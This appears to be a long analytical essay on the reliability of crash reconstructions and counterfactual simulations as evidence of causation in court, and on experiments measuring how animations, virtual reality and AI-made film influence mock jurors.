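If a car was travelling at 40 mph and the court asks what would have happened at 30, a braking model can usually be as reliable for the hypothetical case as for the real one, because engineers have measured how cars stop from both speeds. They can also test the model by staging a collision at each speed, fitting the model to the 40 mph collision, and checking how well it predicts the 30 mph one.

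It is much harder to repeat a test with a surprised driver, because the driver is only surprised the first time. In a Canadian driving-simulator study, each of 52 people faced three emergencies at junctions. Schumann and colleagues, who used the study to test their model of human drivers, kept only each person's first response because reaction times and collision rates changed with repetition, which suggested that people had begun to expect trouble.

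The argument also weakens when the changed condition takes a model outside the range in which it was tested. *Validation of Pedestrian Collision Reconstruction Using the PC-Crash Multibody Pedestrian Model* (Rose, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial crash program with staged collisions. One of the program's settings controls how much a pedestrian's body rebounds from the car. For pedestrians thrown forwards or wrapped over the bonnet, the default value was reasonable at impact speeds below 40 km/h, but above that speed a lower value gave more accurate throw distances. An expert who tunes the program to a real impact at 50 km/h and then simulates one at 35 km/h should therefore change the rebound setting as well as the speed.

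Injuries are harder to extrapolate than stopping distances. The Royal Society points out that a lower speed can occasionally make an injury worse. A slower car arrives later, when the pedestrian has moved further across, so their head might hit the rigid frame instead of the windscreen, which yields a little. A model that predicts injury from impact speed alone would not account for this.

### Matching the real crash

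An expert may defend a simulation by showing that it reproduces the real collision, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because different assumptions can reproduce the same collision and give different results for a slower car. In the earlier worked example, a car doing 40 mph hit a pedestrian at 32 mph. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s² would explain that impact, and on those figures a car at 30 mph would have stopped two metres short of the pedestrian. But a driver who reacted in 1.32 seconds and braked at only 5 m/s², perhaps on a wet road, would also have hit the pedestrian at 32 mph. On these figures, the car at 30 mph would have hit the pedestrian at about 6 mph.

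The two simulations match the real impact equally well but lead to opposite answers to the but-for question. A skid mark could show which is right, since the car brakes for 8.2 metres before the impact in the first simulation and 11.4 metres in the second. But cars with anti-lock brakes leave much fainter marks, or none, and the Royal Society notes that all new cars in the European Union have had such brakes since 2015. A judge could ask the expert which other combinations of inputs would have fitted the evidence, and what each implies for the slower car.

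### Crash programs and measured collisions

Engineers have been testing crash reconstruction programs for decades. Early programs used the depth of the damage to estimate how much a car's speed changed in an impact. Lenard describes a test of one such program, CRASH3, on 53 vehicles in 27 collisions. For collisions between 40 and 48 km/h, the 95 per cent confidence limits were within 14 per cent of the measured change in speed. Other engineers then re-examined the results and pointed out that some individual reconstructions could be wrong by more than 20 per cent. A court considers only one crash, so it can't rely on scattered errors partly cancelling out, as they do when safety researchers study groups of crashes.

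An early study of a related program, *Further Validation of EDCRASH Using the RICSAC Staged Collisions*, compared estimated impact speeds with measurements from twelve staged collisions. The estimates were within −6 to +7 per cent of the measured speeds at the 95 per cent confidence level, and within 3 per cent either way after the researchers optimised the inputs.

Recent results are similar. Fischer, Cormier and Watson (2026), in *A Large-Scale Characterization of PyCrash Collision Model Behavior Using Real-World Collision Data*, compared an open-source program's simulations with data from the cars' event data recorders in real two-vehicle collisions. On average, the simulations were within 1 mph of the recorders and differed from them by 10 per cent or less. This is good evidence that the program's collision physics is sound. But the researchers tuned the settings to each crash, using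 published work and their engineering judgement, so the figures show how accurate the program can be when skilled users have good data. An expert with poorer data, or with a client who wants a certain answer, may get less accurate results.

These tests also concern the impact itself, but whether the slower car would have stopped depends mostly on the second or two before it. A program can simulate very accurately how metal crumples without being able to predict when a driver will brake.

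The Royal Society says that, assuming the physics is correct, there is no universally accepted way to test a simulation's accuracy other than checking how sensitive its predictions are to the inputs. Published tests support each of the common programs, but no set of tests covers every type of crash. The expert therefore has to explain why the published tests are relevant to the crash in dispute.

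### How errors spread

Some input errors produce proportionally smaller errors in the result. When a body slides to rest over a given distance, its speed at the start of the slide is proportional to the square root of the friction. Rose and colleagues recommend friction values between 0.5 and 0.65 for a pedestrian on a dry road. For a slide of 15 metres, those values give starting speeds of 27 and 31 mph, so a 30 per cent difference in friction produces only a 14 per cent difference in speed.

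Stopping in time is different, because the answer depends on a small gap between two large numbers. In the worked example, the slower car needs 33 metres and has 35. An error of about 6 per cent in either figure can remove the whole margin, which is

$$m = d - vt - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where d is the distance available, v the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. If the errors in the inputs are independent, their combined effect is approximately

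$$\sigma_m^2 \approx \sigma_d^2 + (v\,\sigma_t)^2 + \left(\frac{v^2}{2a^2}\,\sigma_a\right)^2$$

where each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of an error. Suppose these are 1 metre for the distance, 0.5 m/s² for the braking and 0.375 seconds for the reaction time, which is roughly the spread in the earlier example. At 30 mph, they contribute 1.0, 0.9 and 5.0 metres. Together they give a standard deviation of 5.2 metres around a margin of only 2.

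Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the driver. Surveying the road distance with no error would only reduce the 5.2 metres to 5.1, and the chance of stopping would stay at about 65 per cent. A party can therefore spend a lot of money on a very accurate model of the street and hardly improve the estimate.

In *Sensitivity Analysis of Virtual Crash Simulation Software Using Design of Experiments (DOE)*, Roberts, Civitanova and colleagues (2025) varied ten inputs over 32 runs of the program Virtual Crash to see which affected where a spinning car came to rest after a collision. The drag of the road surface had a significant effect on both coordinates of the car's final position and on how far it rotated. Earlier papers found the same in the programs they tested. Some inputs also interacted, so an expert who varies them one at a time may underestimate the uncertainty. A sensitivity study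 can help an opponent identify which inputs to question, but it can't establish that the program is accurate.

### Repeated runs

The formula for independent errors doesn't apply once an expert has fitted several inputs to the same crash, because the errors are then related. Of the two simulations that matched the 32 mph impact, the one with the slower reaction also had the harder braking. Experts can account for this by running the simulation many times and keeping only the combinations of inputs that fit the evidence.

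*Statistical Modelling of Pre-Impact Velocities in Car Crashes*, by Kager, Kryven and colleagues, describes how the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which advises Dutch courts, estimated cars' speeds before a crash. The institute used PC-Crash, the program that Rose and colleagues later tested. For each case, it typically ran the program between half a million and two million times with randomly drawn inputs. It scored each run by how well the result matched the evidence from the scene, and kept the best 500. The spread of speeds among those 500 gave a range for the real speed.

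The institute checked the method on controlled test crashes. In every test, the measured speed was between the lowest and highest speeds in the runs the institute kept. This proves little, since a wide enough range will always contain the measured speed. A better check is whether the measured speed falls in the lowest tenth of the runs in about a tenth of the tests, in the next tenth equally often, and so on. Kager and colleagues saw no reason in the results to doubt that it did. They also list crashes the program could not handle, such as those in which a car fell apart.

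Turning such a range into a probability requires an assumption about how likely each speed was before anyone looked at the evidence. The institute assumed that all speeds were equally likely and told courts that it could repeat the calculation with another assumption. A different assumption can change the result. Suppose the evidence is three times as probable if the driver was speeding as it is if he was not. The probability that he was speeding is then 75 per cent if half of all drivers speed on that road, but 43 per cent if a fifth of them do.

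Kager and colleagues propose avoiding this assumption with a significance test, which measures how surprising the evidence would be if the driver had kept to the limit. The test may help a court decide whether he was speeding, but it doesn't give the probability that a slower car would have stopped.

Reporting only one end of the range is also risky. According to the Royal Society, British police have traditionally stated the lowest speed their calculations allow, to favour the driver, though they are now moving towards best estimates. A low figure helps a driver accused of speeding, but it can also make it easier to show that his speeding caused the collision. In the worked example, speeding is a cause of the collision if the impact was at 28 mph but not if it was at 37 mph. If the evidence allows both, an expert who reports only 28 mph omits the figure that supports the driver's best defence.

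### Several experts, one crash

A program's error is only part of a reconstruction's total error, because another expert might have used the same program differently. One way to measure this variation is to have several experts reconstruct the same crash. *Validating Speed Analysis Calculations with Crash Test Data* reports an older exercise in which people at a reconstruction conference estimated the speeds of two vehicles in a crash test. They chose the angles for the calculation in different ways, but most of their results were reliable, especially when they gave a range.

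Real cases provide worse data. *How to reconstruct a motorcycle accident using a combination of numerical simulation* describes a dispute over a crash in which a driver killed a motorcyclist. Several experts calculated the speeds and got inconsistent results. They had used different methods, and some had only a screen recording of the security footage, with fewer frames per second than the original.

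Spek's *Collaborative study on the estimation of EES-values* describes a particularly good design for such exercises. Reconstructionists looked at damaged cars from unpublished crash tests and estimated the energy-equivalent speed, which is the speed of an impact that would absorb the same energy as the damage did. Twenty-five people took part in 2012 and 49 in 2014. They gave a best guess and an interval they expected to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time (90 per cent in the second exercise), and learned the answer before the next test. This design can show whether experts are overconfident as well as whether they are accurate, and a court could learn a lot from an expert's own score.

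Answers to the counterfactual question can't be scored the same way. Lazarenko and Wach, in *Competencies of Road accident experts*, describe an exercise in which 13 experts from 12 countries received a fictitious police report, a sketch with brake marks and the cars' speeds before the crash. They had to say whether speeding could count as the cause when the other driver had failed to give way. Such an exercise can show how far experts agree, but not which of them is right, because there is no measured answer to compare theirs with. They may also agree on a wrong answer because they all assume the same reaction time.

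### Scenes built from video

Software can now build a three-dimensional scene from ordinary video, using methods often called neural rendering. It adjusts a model of the scene until pictures of the model match the recorded frames. A neural radiance field stores the colour and density of each point in space, usually in a neural network, while Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many soft, translucent blobs. Both are designed to produce pictures that look right, so the distances in the model may still be wrong.

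*A Comparative Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting* (2026) tested several of these methods for use in robotics. One type of Gaussian splatting had among the smallest deviations from the true surfaces, but it left gaps. Other methods balanced accuracy and completeness better and produced the most plausible-looking scenes. So a viewer can't tell which surfaces are most accurate by how realistic the scene looks.

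In a collision case, such gaps would matter most where they affect what the driver can see. If the software leaves a hole in its model of a parked car, a simulated driver may see a child through it half a second before the real driver could have.

Tests at crime scenes are at an early stage. In *A forensic evaluation framework for egocentric foundation models*, Onwubiko, Bano and Moreno-García (2026) walked through four staged crime-scene rooms wearing a Meta recording device, and used a Meta model to reconstruct the rooms and label the objects. The model produced recognisable rooms and furniture, with some noisy or broken surfaces. It was less consistent with small objects and had no category for bloodstains or fingerprints. The researchers could not measure the error because they had no accurate reference model of the rooms. They warn that good results on standard benchmarks don't establish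 that a system is suitable for forensic work.

Measuring speed from video is easier to validate, because a test car can carry an accurate satellite receiver. In *Validation of SynthEyes for Use in Collision Reconstruction*, Perera, Griffiths and Prentice (2025) compared speeds calculated from dashcam footage with those from a satellite receiver. They judged SynthEyes viable across a wide range of vehicle motion, and advised users to follow a standard procedure, import three-dimensional scene data and filter the results.

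### Simulated drivers

Most of the uncertainty in the worked example came from the reaction time, so a good model of drivers could improve a reconstruction more than a better model of the road. The active-inference model of Schumann and colleagues has passed one of the more demanding tests. They fitted it to emergencies with a car braking ahead and an oncoming car drifting across, then tested it on the Canadian data, in which a car turns right at a junction without giving way.

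The test had two versions, each with 26 human responses and 96 simulations. Like the human drivers, the model avoided most collisions when the other car started from rest and often crashed when the other car kept moving. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. This is impressive for a psychological model facing a new situation, but a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres in 0.2 seconds, and the slower car in the worked example stops with only two metres to spare.

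The model was less accurate when the oncoming car drifted only partly into the lane. It typically steered at least half a second later than people did, even though the team had used data from this emergency to set its parameters. Its reaction times also varied less than human ones, probably because every simulated driver had the same parameters. In court, this narrow spread makes the result look more certain than it is. About a tenth of the people in the harder junction test crashed without any visible reaction, perhaps because of distraction, which the model doesn't represent.

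The result can depend heavily on a setting that jurors would never see. The model evaluates a limited number of plans before it acts, because people under pressure can't consider everything. When the team allowed ten times as many plans, the collision rate in one version of the oncoming-car emergency fell from 82 to 52 per cent. An expert could truthfully describe the model as "an attentive driver" with either limit.

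The training data for learned models contains few crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes CrashSim, which is meant to correct this. It starts from a recorded traffic scene, finds a real crash that developed in a similar way, and uses that crash to guide a generator trained on ordinary driving. The emergency response took up 32 per cent of the sequence in real crashes, 22 per cent in CrashSim's crashes, and 12 per cent in those generated without the real examples. Vehicles from two older generators mostly kept accelerating into the collision.

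CrashSim is therefore more realistic than its predecessors, but its simulated drivers still spend too little of the sequence trying to avoid the crash. It also closely matches how often each type of crash occurs, though its developers had given it those statistics as guidance. They built it to test self-driving cars, which requires a realistic collection of crashes. Because CrashSim steers its scenes towards crashes and near-crashes, a court can't use it to find out whether the slower car would have crashed at all.

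### Generated film and the laws of motion

A video generator has no separate step that computes forces, so an expert has to check the physics afterwards. Some of these checks are simple. If the film shows a car braking from 30 mph to a stop in 9 metres, the car has slowed at about 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road. An engineer can measure this from the frames if the film's scale and timing are right.

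Passing such a check shows only that the motion was physically possible. A car that brakes half a second earlier than the real driver would have also obeys the laws of physics, and it may stop in time when the real driver would not have. An expert could also keep generating films until one passed, and the result would then reflect the number of attempts and be little evidence of the generator's accuracy.

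The fairest test compares the generated video with a counterfactual whose outcome is known, as Zhang and colleagues did in a driving simulator. But their scores measure whether the right event appears in the video, so they don't show that a model can predict a stopping distance to within two metres. Real streets are also more complicated than simulated ones.

### What a particular person would have chosen

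Language models can already be good at sorting evidence about real crashes. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use reports, diagrams and recorder data from 277 rear-end collisions to identify which car struck the other and which recorder entry belonged to the collision. The models made no mistakes, while research analysts without training in reconstruction got three of the 39 hardest cases wrong. But the answers to these questions were in the records, whereas there is no record of what a patient who never heard about a risk would have decided if she had.

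Researchers could test a model on patients who did receive the warning, by hiding each patient's decision and asking the model to predict it. Overall accuracy could be misleading, however. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients go ahead with an operation after hearing the risk. A model that always predicts "she would have gone ahead" is right 90 per cent of the time, but it is wrong about every patient who would have refused, and those are the patients with a good claim.

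Now suppose that a model better at detecting refusals identifies six of the ten people who refuse, but also wrongly predicts a refusal for nine of the other 90. Its overall accuracy is lower, at 87 per cent. Only six of its 15 predicted refusals are correct, or 40 per cent, which would not satisfy the civil standard of proof. A court told only the overall accuracy would greatly overestimate how reliable a predicted refusal is.

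The description of the patient is a further problem because it is usually written after the injury, for the lawsuit. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added one false detail to realistic medical case descriptions. Several language models repeated or elaborated on the detail in 50 to 82 per cent of their answers. A model might do the same with a statement that the patient "had always been cautious about surgery", whether or not it is true.

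Running the model a thousand times doesn't show that its reconstruction is accurate. If it outputs "refuse" in 900 runs, that describes how the model responds to the prompt. It means a 90 per cent chance that the patient would have refused only if about nine in ten real patients with such a score did refuse. Agreement between several models is also weak support, since they may have learned the same stereotypes from similar text.

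How much of this matters depends on the legal question. In claims against doctors, many American courts ask what a reasonable patient would have decided. Evidence about patients in general is relevant to that, though surveys of real patients would provide it more directly than a language model. Where courts ask what the particular patient would have done, her medical history, her earlier decisions and testimony from people who knew her seem a better guide than a model's prediction for someone like her.

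### From an error rate to one case

Under *Daubert*, courts consider a method's known or potential error rate, and a proponent may offer a single number. The first check is how many separate cases it comes from. Xu and colleagues report 100 per cent accuracy over 4,155 trials, which works out at 15 runs for each of the 277 crashes. Repeated runs on the same crash do not count as separate cases. With no errors in 277 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With no errors in the 39 hard cases, it could be as high as 7 per cent.

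An error rate also has to be compared with the margin in the case, because the same method can be safe to rely on in one case and not in another. Suppose a method estimates impact speed to within 3 mph of the truth in 95 per cent of tests. In the worked example, the lawful speed would have prevented the collision if the real impact speed was below about 35 mph. If the method gives 25 mph, even a large error would not change the conclusion. If it gives 34 mph, there is roughly a one in four chance that the true speed was above 35 mph and that a car at the lawful speed would still have hit the pedestrian.

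Close cases are probably more common in court than in the tests. When it is obvious whether a car would have stopped, the parties have less reason to pay for a trial. The disputed cases are more likely to have poor footage, missing recorder data or a margin of a metre or two. An error rate from well-documented crashes will therefore probably be too low for court cases, even if the researchers measured it honestly.

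The best evidence would come from tests on crashes that resemble the disputed one in speed, road surface, type of impact and quality of data, with experts who set their inputs before seeing the answer. The testers would also need access to the program. Even then, the error rate would measure how often the method fails in similar cases, but it would not establish whether the driver in the disputed crash was looking at the road.

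## Do jurors give vivid reconstructions too much weight?

An accurate reconstruction can still mislead jurors who take it to be more certain than it is. In the earlier worked example, the slower car stops in 65 runs out of 100, but a film that uses the middle value of every input only shows the car stopping. A juror who accepts the expert's figures should come away 65 per cent sure that the car would have stopped, so one who comes away 95 per cent sure has given the film too much weight. Both jurors would find in a lawsuit that the speeding caused the collision, but only the one who is 95 per cent sure might convict in a criminal trial.

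A reconstruction has too much influence when it sways jurors more than the evidence behind it warrants. Psychologists can easily test whether a reconstruction sways people by running the same mock trial with and without it, but testing whether it sways them too much is harder. If more mock jurors side with the injured person after watching a reconstruction, it may have misled them, or it may have helped them follow testimony that the other group had not understood. To tell which happened, researchers need a benchmark, such as physical evidence that makes one answer much more likely than the other.

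### A fall from a roof

In an experiment published in 1997, the psychologists Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn asked mock jurors whether someone who died in a fall from a building had slipped or jumped, and included a benchmark for their decisions. The body lay either 5 to 10 feet or 20 to 25 feet from the edge, and a computer animation of the fall either agreed with the other evidence or contradicted it (Norris 2012, *New Voices*).

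The distance is good evidence because a falling body keeps the sideways speed it had at the edge. By a rough calculation, a fall from a roof 15 metres up takes about 1.75 seconds. Landing 5 to 10 feet out requires a sideways speed of 0.9 to 1.7 metres per second, a walking pace. Landing 20 to 25 feet out requires 3.5 to 4.4 metres per second, which takes a run or a strong leap.

The animation made jurors' decisions more accurate when it agreed with the physical evidence. When it contradicted that evidence, it misled a significant number of them into believing that a person who had only slipped could land 20 to 25 feet away.

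This is probably the clearest evidence that jurors can give an animation too much weight, because these jurors already had the fact they needed to reject it. But they could only use that fact if they knew roughly how far a falling person travels, and most people don't. They may have assumed that the film showed something physically possible, when an animator can make a body land anywhere. Jurors could easily make the same mistake about a braking car, since few of them would notice that a car in a film had stopped in an impossibly short distance.

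### A murder defendant's version of events

Rempel and Burke (2022) used other testimony as their benchmark. They gave 238 undergraduates the transcript of a fictitious second-degree murder trial and the defendant's testimony. Some students only heard him testify, some also saw still images, and some saw an animation of his version of events. Important testimony from others supported his version for half the students and conflicted with it for the other half. Rempel's thesis, *Technology On Trial*, has the same design and describes a laboratory setting.

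Students who saw the animation were much more likely to acquit (odds ratio 5.08). If 30 out of 100 jurors would have acquitted without it, that ratio means about 69 would acquit with it. Still images had no comparable effect. The animation only depicted what the defendant had already said, but it helped him whether or not the other testimony matched his story.

With about 40 students in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two situations, so the animation may have helped the defendant more when the other testimony supported him. The result also may not carry over to a prosecutor's film, because a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A defendant only has to raise a reasonable doubt, and a film that makes an unlikely story easy to imagine might be enough.

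### The truck that would have missed

One experiment tested counterfactual films and found no effect. *Seeing is believing; or is it?* (Bennett, Leibman and Fetter, 1999) adapted a real case from Indiana. A sixteen-year-old girl pulled out of a side road in front of a food company's delivery truck, and the collision left her with massive brain damage. The speed limit was 55 mph, but a sign before the junction advised 40. Her reconstruction expert calculated that the truck was doing 50 mph when it hit her.

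The expert's seven simulations came from the real trial and lasted about two minutes in total. Three showed the collision as he believed it had happened. The other four were counterfactual. In two, the truck kept to 40 mph and missed the girl's car by about 62 feet, and in the other two it kept to 45 mph and missed it by less.

The researchers put these into a four-hour videotaped trial and recruited 525 students, who formed 83 juries and deliberated for up to two hours. Forty-five juries saw the simulations. The other 38 heard the same expert describe the same alternatives in words, with an aerial photograph and a chart of the road. The juries then divided the fault among the company, the girl and the State of Indiana, which was responsible for the junction.

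The juries that saw the simulations blamed the company slightly less, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. The researchers wondered whether jurors had overlooked two minutes of film in a four-hour trial. In a second study, they stopped the tape right after the expert's testimony and asked 104 students to decide individually.

| | With simulations | Without simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
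| Juries: company's share of fault | 17.2% | 21.2% |
| Juries: girl's share of fault | 63.8% | 62.7% |
| Juries: total damages | $3.64 million | $3.32 million |
| Individuals: company's share of fault | 43.2% | 39.1% |
| Individuals: girl's share of fault | 39.8% | 42.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The students in the second study thought the simulations were high quality, so poor graphics don't seem to explain the result.

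The girl's lawyer in the real case interviewed the jurors afterwards and was convinced that the simulations had been decisive. Bennett and colleagues give a reason to doubt such impressions. Of the students who saw the simulations before deliberating, 38 per cent agreed that this had led them to blame the company more, yet their juries did not blame it more than the other juries did.

The paper goes too far in calling its first study "strong empirical evidence" that the simulations were ineffective. The two studies make a very large effect unlikely, but they don't rule out one that a litigant would pay for. Calculated from the published figures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the simulations' effect on the company's share of fault runs from about 12 percentage points lower to 4 points higher in the first study, and from about 6 points lower to 14 points higher in the second. With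 damages of $3.5 million, 14 points of fault would be worth almost half a million dollars.

The first study also had a flaw that may have hidden an effect. In the version with simulations, the company's lawyer said in his closing argument that the truck at 40 mph had missed by two feet instead of 62, and the girl's lawyer corrected him. This exchange, which the juries without simulations didn't hear, could have made the simulations look less reliable. The second study ended before the closing arguments, and its difference was small but in the predicted direction.

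There may also have been a good reason to give these films little weight. The truck in them never brakes. It misses the girl's car only because it has been travelling more slowly since the warning sign and so reaches the junction later. The Washington judges in *Channel v. Mills* held that this kind of argument was irrelevant. Some of the students may have thought the same without knowing the law, though nobody asked them.

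### Why the results differ

Bennett and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that their case was too familiar. Most jurors drive, so they can picture a truck approaching a junction without help. Earlier research had suggested that jurors fit the evidence into a story, and once they have a story, a film of it adds little. On this view, films should matter more when the event is outside the jurors' experience.

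In 2006, Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson found that animation influenced mock jurors' decisions about an unfamiliar event, a plane crash, but not about a familiar one, a car accident. This fits the other results fairly well, since few people have seen anyone fall from a roof. Norris (2014), in *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making*, reports that Dunn and her colleagues still thought researchers understood little about when and why animations cause problems.

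Vivid reconstructions may sway jurors because people mistake ease of imagining for truth. The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013) explains that photographs can help people picture a claim and call related ideas to mind, and that people tend to believe claims that come to mind easily, even when the picture proves nothing. If jurors can already picture a car crash, a film of one makes it only a little easier to imagine.

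But people can be familiar with driving without knowing how cars stop. In the worked example, the car at 40 mph hits the pedestrian at 32 mph. Many people would probably guess that a car going 10 mph slower would hit at about 22 mph, but it stops in time. A film of the slower car could correct that mistake, and jurors who changed their minds because of it would be giving the evidence the weight it deserved. The film would be just as persuasive, though, if the expert had assumed that the driver reacted unrealistically quickly.

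The experiments also differed in how much else the jurors had to think about. The Indiana juries heard hours of other evidence and argued about it, whereas the students in the murder case mostly read a transcript, so an animation would have stood out to them.

Films might influence jurors more in real trials than in these experiments, because real jurors often have to remember the evidence for longer. Norris describes a 1999 study in which Morell tested mock jurors two weeks after they had heard an expert. Those who had seen an animation remembered more than those who had seen only ordinary visual aids or diagrams. The students in the Indiana experiment decided within hours of hearing the expert, but the real trial took 13 days. By the end of a trial that long, jurors may remember the film of the truck missing the car much better than the cross-examination about its speed.

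### Hindsight

Films can also affect whether jurors think a driver was careless. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was to people who know it happened, as jurors in a collision case always do. Roese and Vohs (2012) point out in *Hindsight Bias* that the law in many countries allows a court to judge defendants only by what they could reasonably have known at the time.

One way to measure the bias is to compare two groups. People in the foresight group see the events up to a certain point and estimate how likely an accident is. People in the hindsight group learn what happened, try to disregard it, and estimate what they would have said without knowing. The bias is the difference between the average estimates:

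$$\text{hindsight bias} = P_{\text{hindsight}} - P_{\text{foresight}}$$

The psychologist Neal Roese and his colleagues used this method in *The Propensity Effect* (2006) to test whether animations make the bias worse. According to the University of Illinois' *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say*, 117 undergraduates took part, and the two animations came from real court cases. One, 19 seconds long, showed a car pull out to pass an 18-wheeler and hit an oncoming truck. The other, 11 seconds long, showed a semi-trailer avoid a slow vehicle turning into its path and hit a bus. Both showed the road from above. Some students saw the whole animation, and others saw a version that stopped before the accident. A comparison group got text and diagrams instead.

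The students' hindsight bias was more than twice as large with the animations as with the text and diagrams. Roese told the university that animations make people "more punitive", but the students estimated how likely various outcomes were, and the university's account describes no verdicts or penalties. The result therefore doesn't show that an animation doubles the chance of losing a case.

The study also found that when the film stopped shortly before the accident, students who had not seen the outcome thought an accident was more likely than students who had seen it did. Roese and his colleagues call this reversal of hindsight bias the propensity effect, which gives the study its title. The effect appeared only with animations that stopped close to the accident. They think this happens because moving objects can strongly suggest where they are heading. Someone who has just watched a truck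 swerve into the path of a bus may feel certain of a crash, even though the bus might still brake.

Calvillo and Gomes (2010), in *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*, asked some viewers to stop each of eight animations as soon as they were certain there would be an accident. Others watched each animation to the end, then replayed it and stopped it when they thought a new viewer would be certain. They stopped the animations later than the first group did. Calvillo and Gomes call this hindsight bias, but it looks more like the propensity effect, because people who knew the outcome overestimated how long new viewers would take to become certain.

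A judge might order the parties to cut an animation just before the impact to spare jurors an upsetting scene. Given these findings, that could make the collision seem even more inevitable than showing it would. An overhead view has a separate problem because it lets jurors watch two vehicles converge when neither driver could see the other.

Hindsight bias affects the question of negligence more directly than the but-for question. But the same jurors often decide both, so a film offered as evidence of causation may also influence their view of negligence. Suppose a jury in the Santa Monica case saw a film in which the Waymo car stops from 15 mph and the child escapes unhurt. The film would be evidence only of what would have happened at that speed. Jurors would still have to decide whether a prudent driver would have been going that slowly, and after seeing the film they might think it obvious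 that a prudent driver would have been.

Roese and Vohs discuss whether thinking about how things could have gone differently reduces hindsight bias by reminding people that the outcome was not inevitable. As Norris reports, they also warn that a counterfactual can make the bias worse if it draws attention to one prominent cause that neatly explains the outcome. A film of the slower car stopping in time draws attention to speed in this way. The Indiana experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger in court, because it measured fault and damages but not how foreseeable participants thought the accident had been.

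### Viewpoint, colour and headsets

A simulation computes where everything is at each moment, but someone has to decide where to put the camera and what the cars look like. These choices can affect blame without changing the physics. Norris found stark differences in how much people blamed those involved in an animated road accident, depending on whether they saw it from above or from inside a car.

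Even the model of car can affect how people assign blame. Norris and Reeves showed people the same accident with either a Range Rover Sport or a Volkswagen Touran. In black and white, the model made no significant difference to estimates of speed or responsibility. In a second experiment, the cars were red or beige, and the model affected blame but the colour did not. An expert may properly depict the actual car, but the car's appearance has no bearing on whether it would have stopped.

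Lawyers already use viewpoint deliberately. Norris describes *Connecticut v. Murtha*, in which a police officer faced a manslaughter charge after shooting a suspect during a car chase. The defence took footage from another patrol car and inserted a short animation of the suspect's car as the officer might have seen it coming towards him. The jury acquitted the officer, but we can't tell from a single verdict whether the animation changed the outcome.

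Virtual reality lets jurors view a scene as if they were inside it. In *VR in the Courtroom* (2021), participants heard opening statements from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer about a simulated fatal hit-and-run, then viewed the scene through a headset or in photographs. According to Scimex's *Bringing the jury to the crime scene via a 3D headset*, the headset users among the 30 participants remembered the scene better and placed things in it more accurately. About 87 per cent of them chose death by dangerous driving, while the photograph group split 53 to 47 between that and the less serious verdict of careless driving.

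The better recall is an advantage, but the greater agreement isn't evidence that the verdicts were right, because a misleading reconstruction could also make jurors agree. The groups were also very small. If each had 15 members, as the percentages suggest, a difference in verdicts at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. Scimex also reports that the headset users were 9.5 times more likely to choose the same verdict. That figure can't be the ratio of the percentages, since 87 is only about 1.6 times 53.

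In an earlier study, Carolin Reichherzer, a researcher at the same university, staged a burglary in a room. Ten people walked through the room, ten saw photographs of it and ten viewed it through a headset, for four minutes each. The Lead South Australia's *Virtual reality more reliable than photographs for jurors* reports that those who visited the room or used a headset remembered it better than those who saw photographs.

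A vivid reconstruction can also expose a mistake. *From Presentation to Presence* (Bunker, 2019) describes a mock trial about whether a surgeon had implanted a stent upside down. A defence witness who had been at the operation put on a headset and re-enacted her part while jurors watched her view on a large screen. The re-enactment showed that she could not have seen the surgeon's hands or wrists, and her credibility suffered. If the model of the operating room was accurate, the reconstruction deserved that influence. But the demonstration had no comparison group, so it can't show how jurors would have treated an inaccurate model.

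### Film made by AI

Most of these experiments used graphics that look crude today. No known experiment tests how jurors respond to AI-made film, counterfactual or otherwise. Photorealistic film might be more persuasive because viewers can more easily mistake it for a recording. But people who see fake videos every day may have learned to distrust realistic film. A consultant on the Indiana experiment suggested in the 1990s that jurors who knew more about computers might be less impressed by simulations.

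It is just as hard to guess how jurors would react to the label "AI-generated". Some might take it as a warning, and others might assume the computer is neutral and infallible, which is the mistake that worried the court in *Serge*.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studied jurors and AI, but in cases where an AI system may have caused harm. Its 199 American participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. A third gave the AI some of the blame. When the researchers explained that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, that share often went to the victim or the user. So some people treat an AI system as a participant with responsibilities of its own, but this finding doesn't show whether they would also trust it as a witness.

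### How far mock trials resemble real ones

Most of these studies used students, who are younger than most jurors and have probably driven less. They usually decided alone, after a short presentation. They also knew that nobody would go to prison or lose money because of their answer, which Norris considers a basic limitation of research with mock juries. A typical experiment changes one or two things in a simple case, whereas in a real trial lawyers can challenge a film through cross-examination and jurors weigh it against many other exhibits.

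The Indiana experiment came closest to a real trial, with a real case, two opposing experts, the judge's instructions and group deliberation. It differed from the other experiments in so many ways that the familiar subject, the long trial or the deliberation could each explain the result, so it doesn't establish that films lose their influence under realistic conditions. The individuals in its second study blamed the company about twice as much as the juries in the first, with or without simulations. Those individuals had not deliberated, but they had not heard the defence's case either, so the comparison doesn't show how much deliberation contributed.

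An experiment could settle the question by testing the same collision and the same counterfactual film in a familiar and an unfamiliar setting, with and without deliberation. It would also have to vary how strongly the evidence supported the film.

### Telling jurors to be careful

The usual remedy is an instruction from the judge. In *Serge*, the judge told jurors in a long instruction that the film was only an illustration. *Animation Jury Instruction* reproduces that instruction and recommends it as a model. The best evidence on whether jurors can follow such an instruction comes from three experiments with still images.

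In *Picturing Pain and Suffering* (2021), Park and Feigenson had participants read testimony from a man with damaged eyesight and from his expert. Some also saw simulated photographs of the world as he now saw it. The researchers told some of them to treat the images as substantive evidence and others to treat them as illustrative aids. Participants who saw the images awarded the man significantly more for pain and suffering than those who did not.

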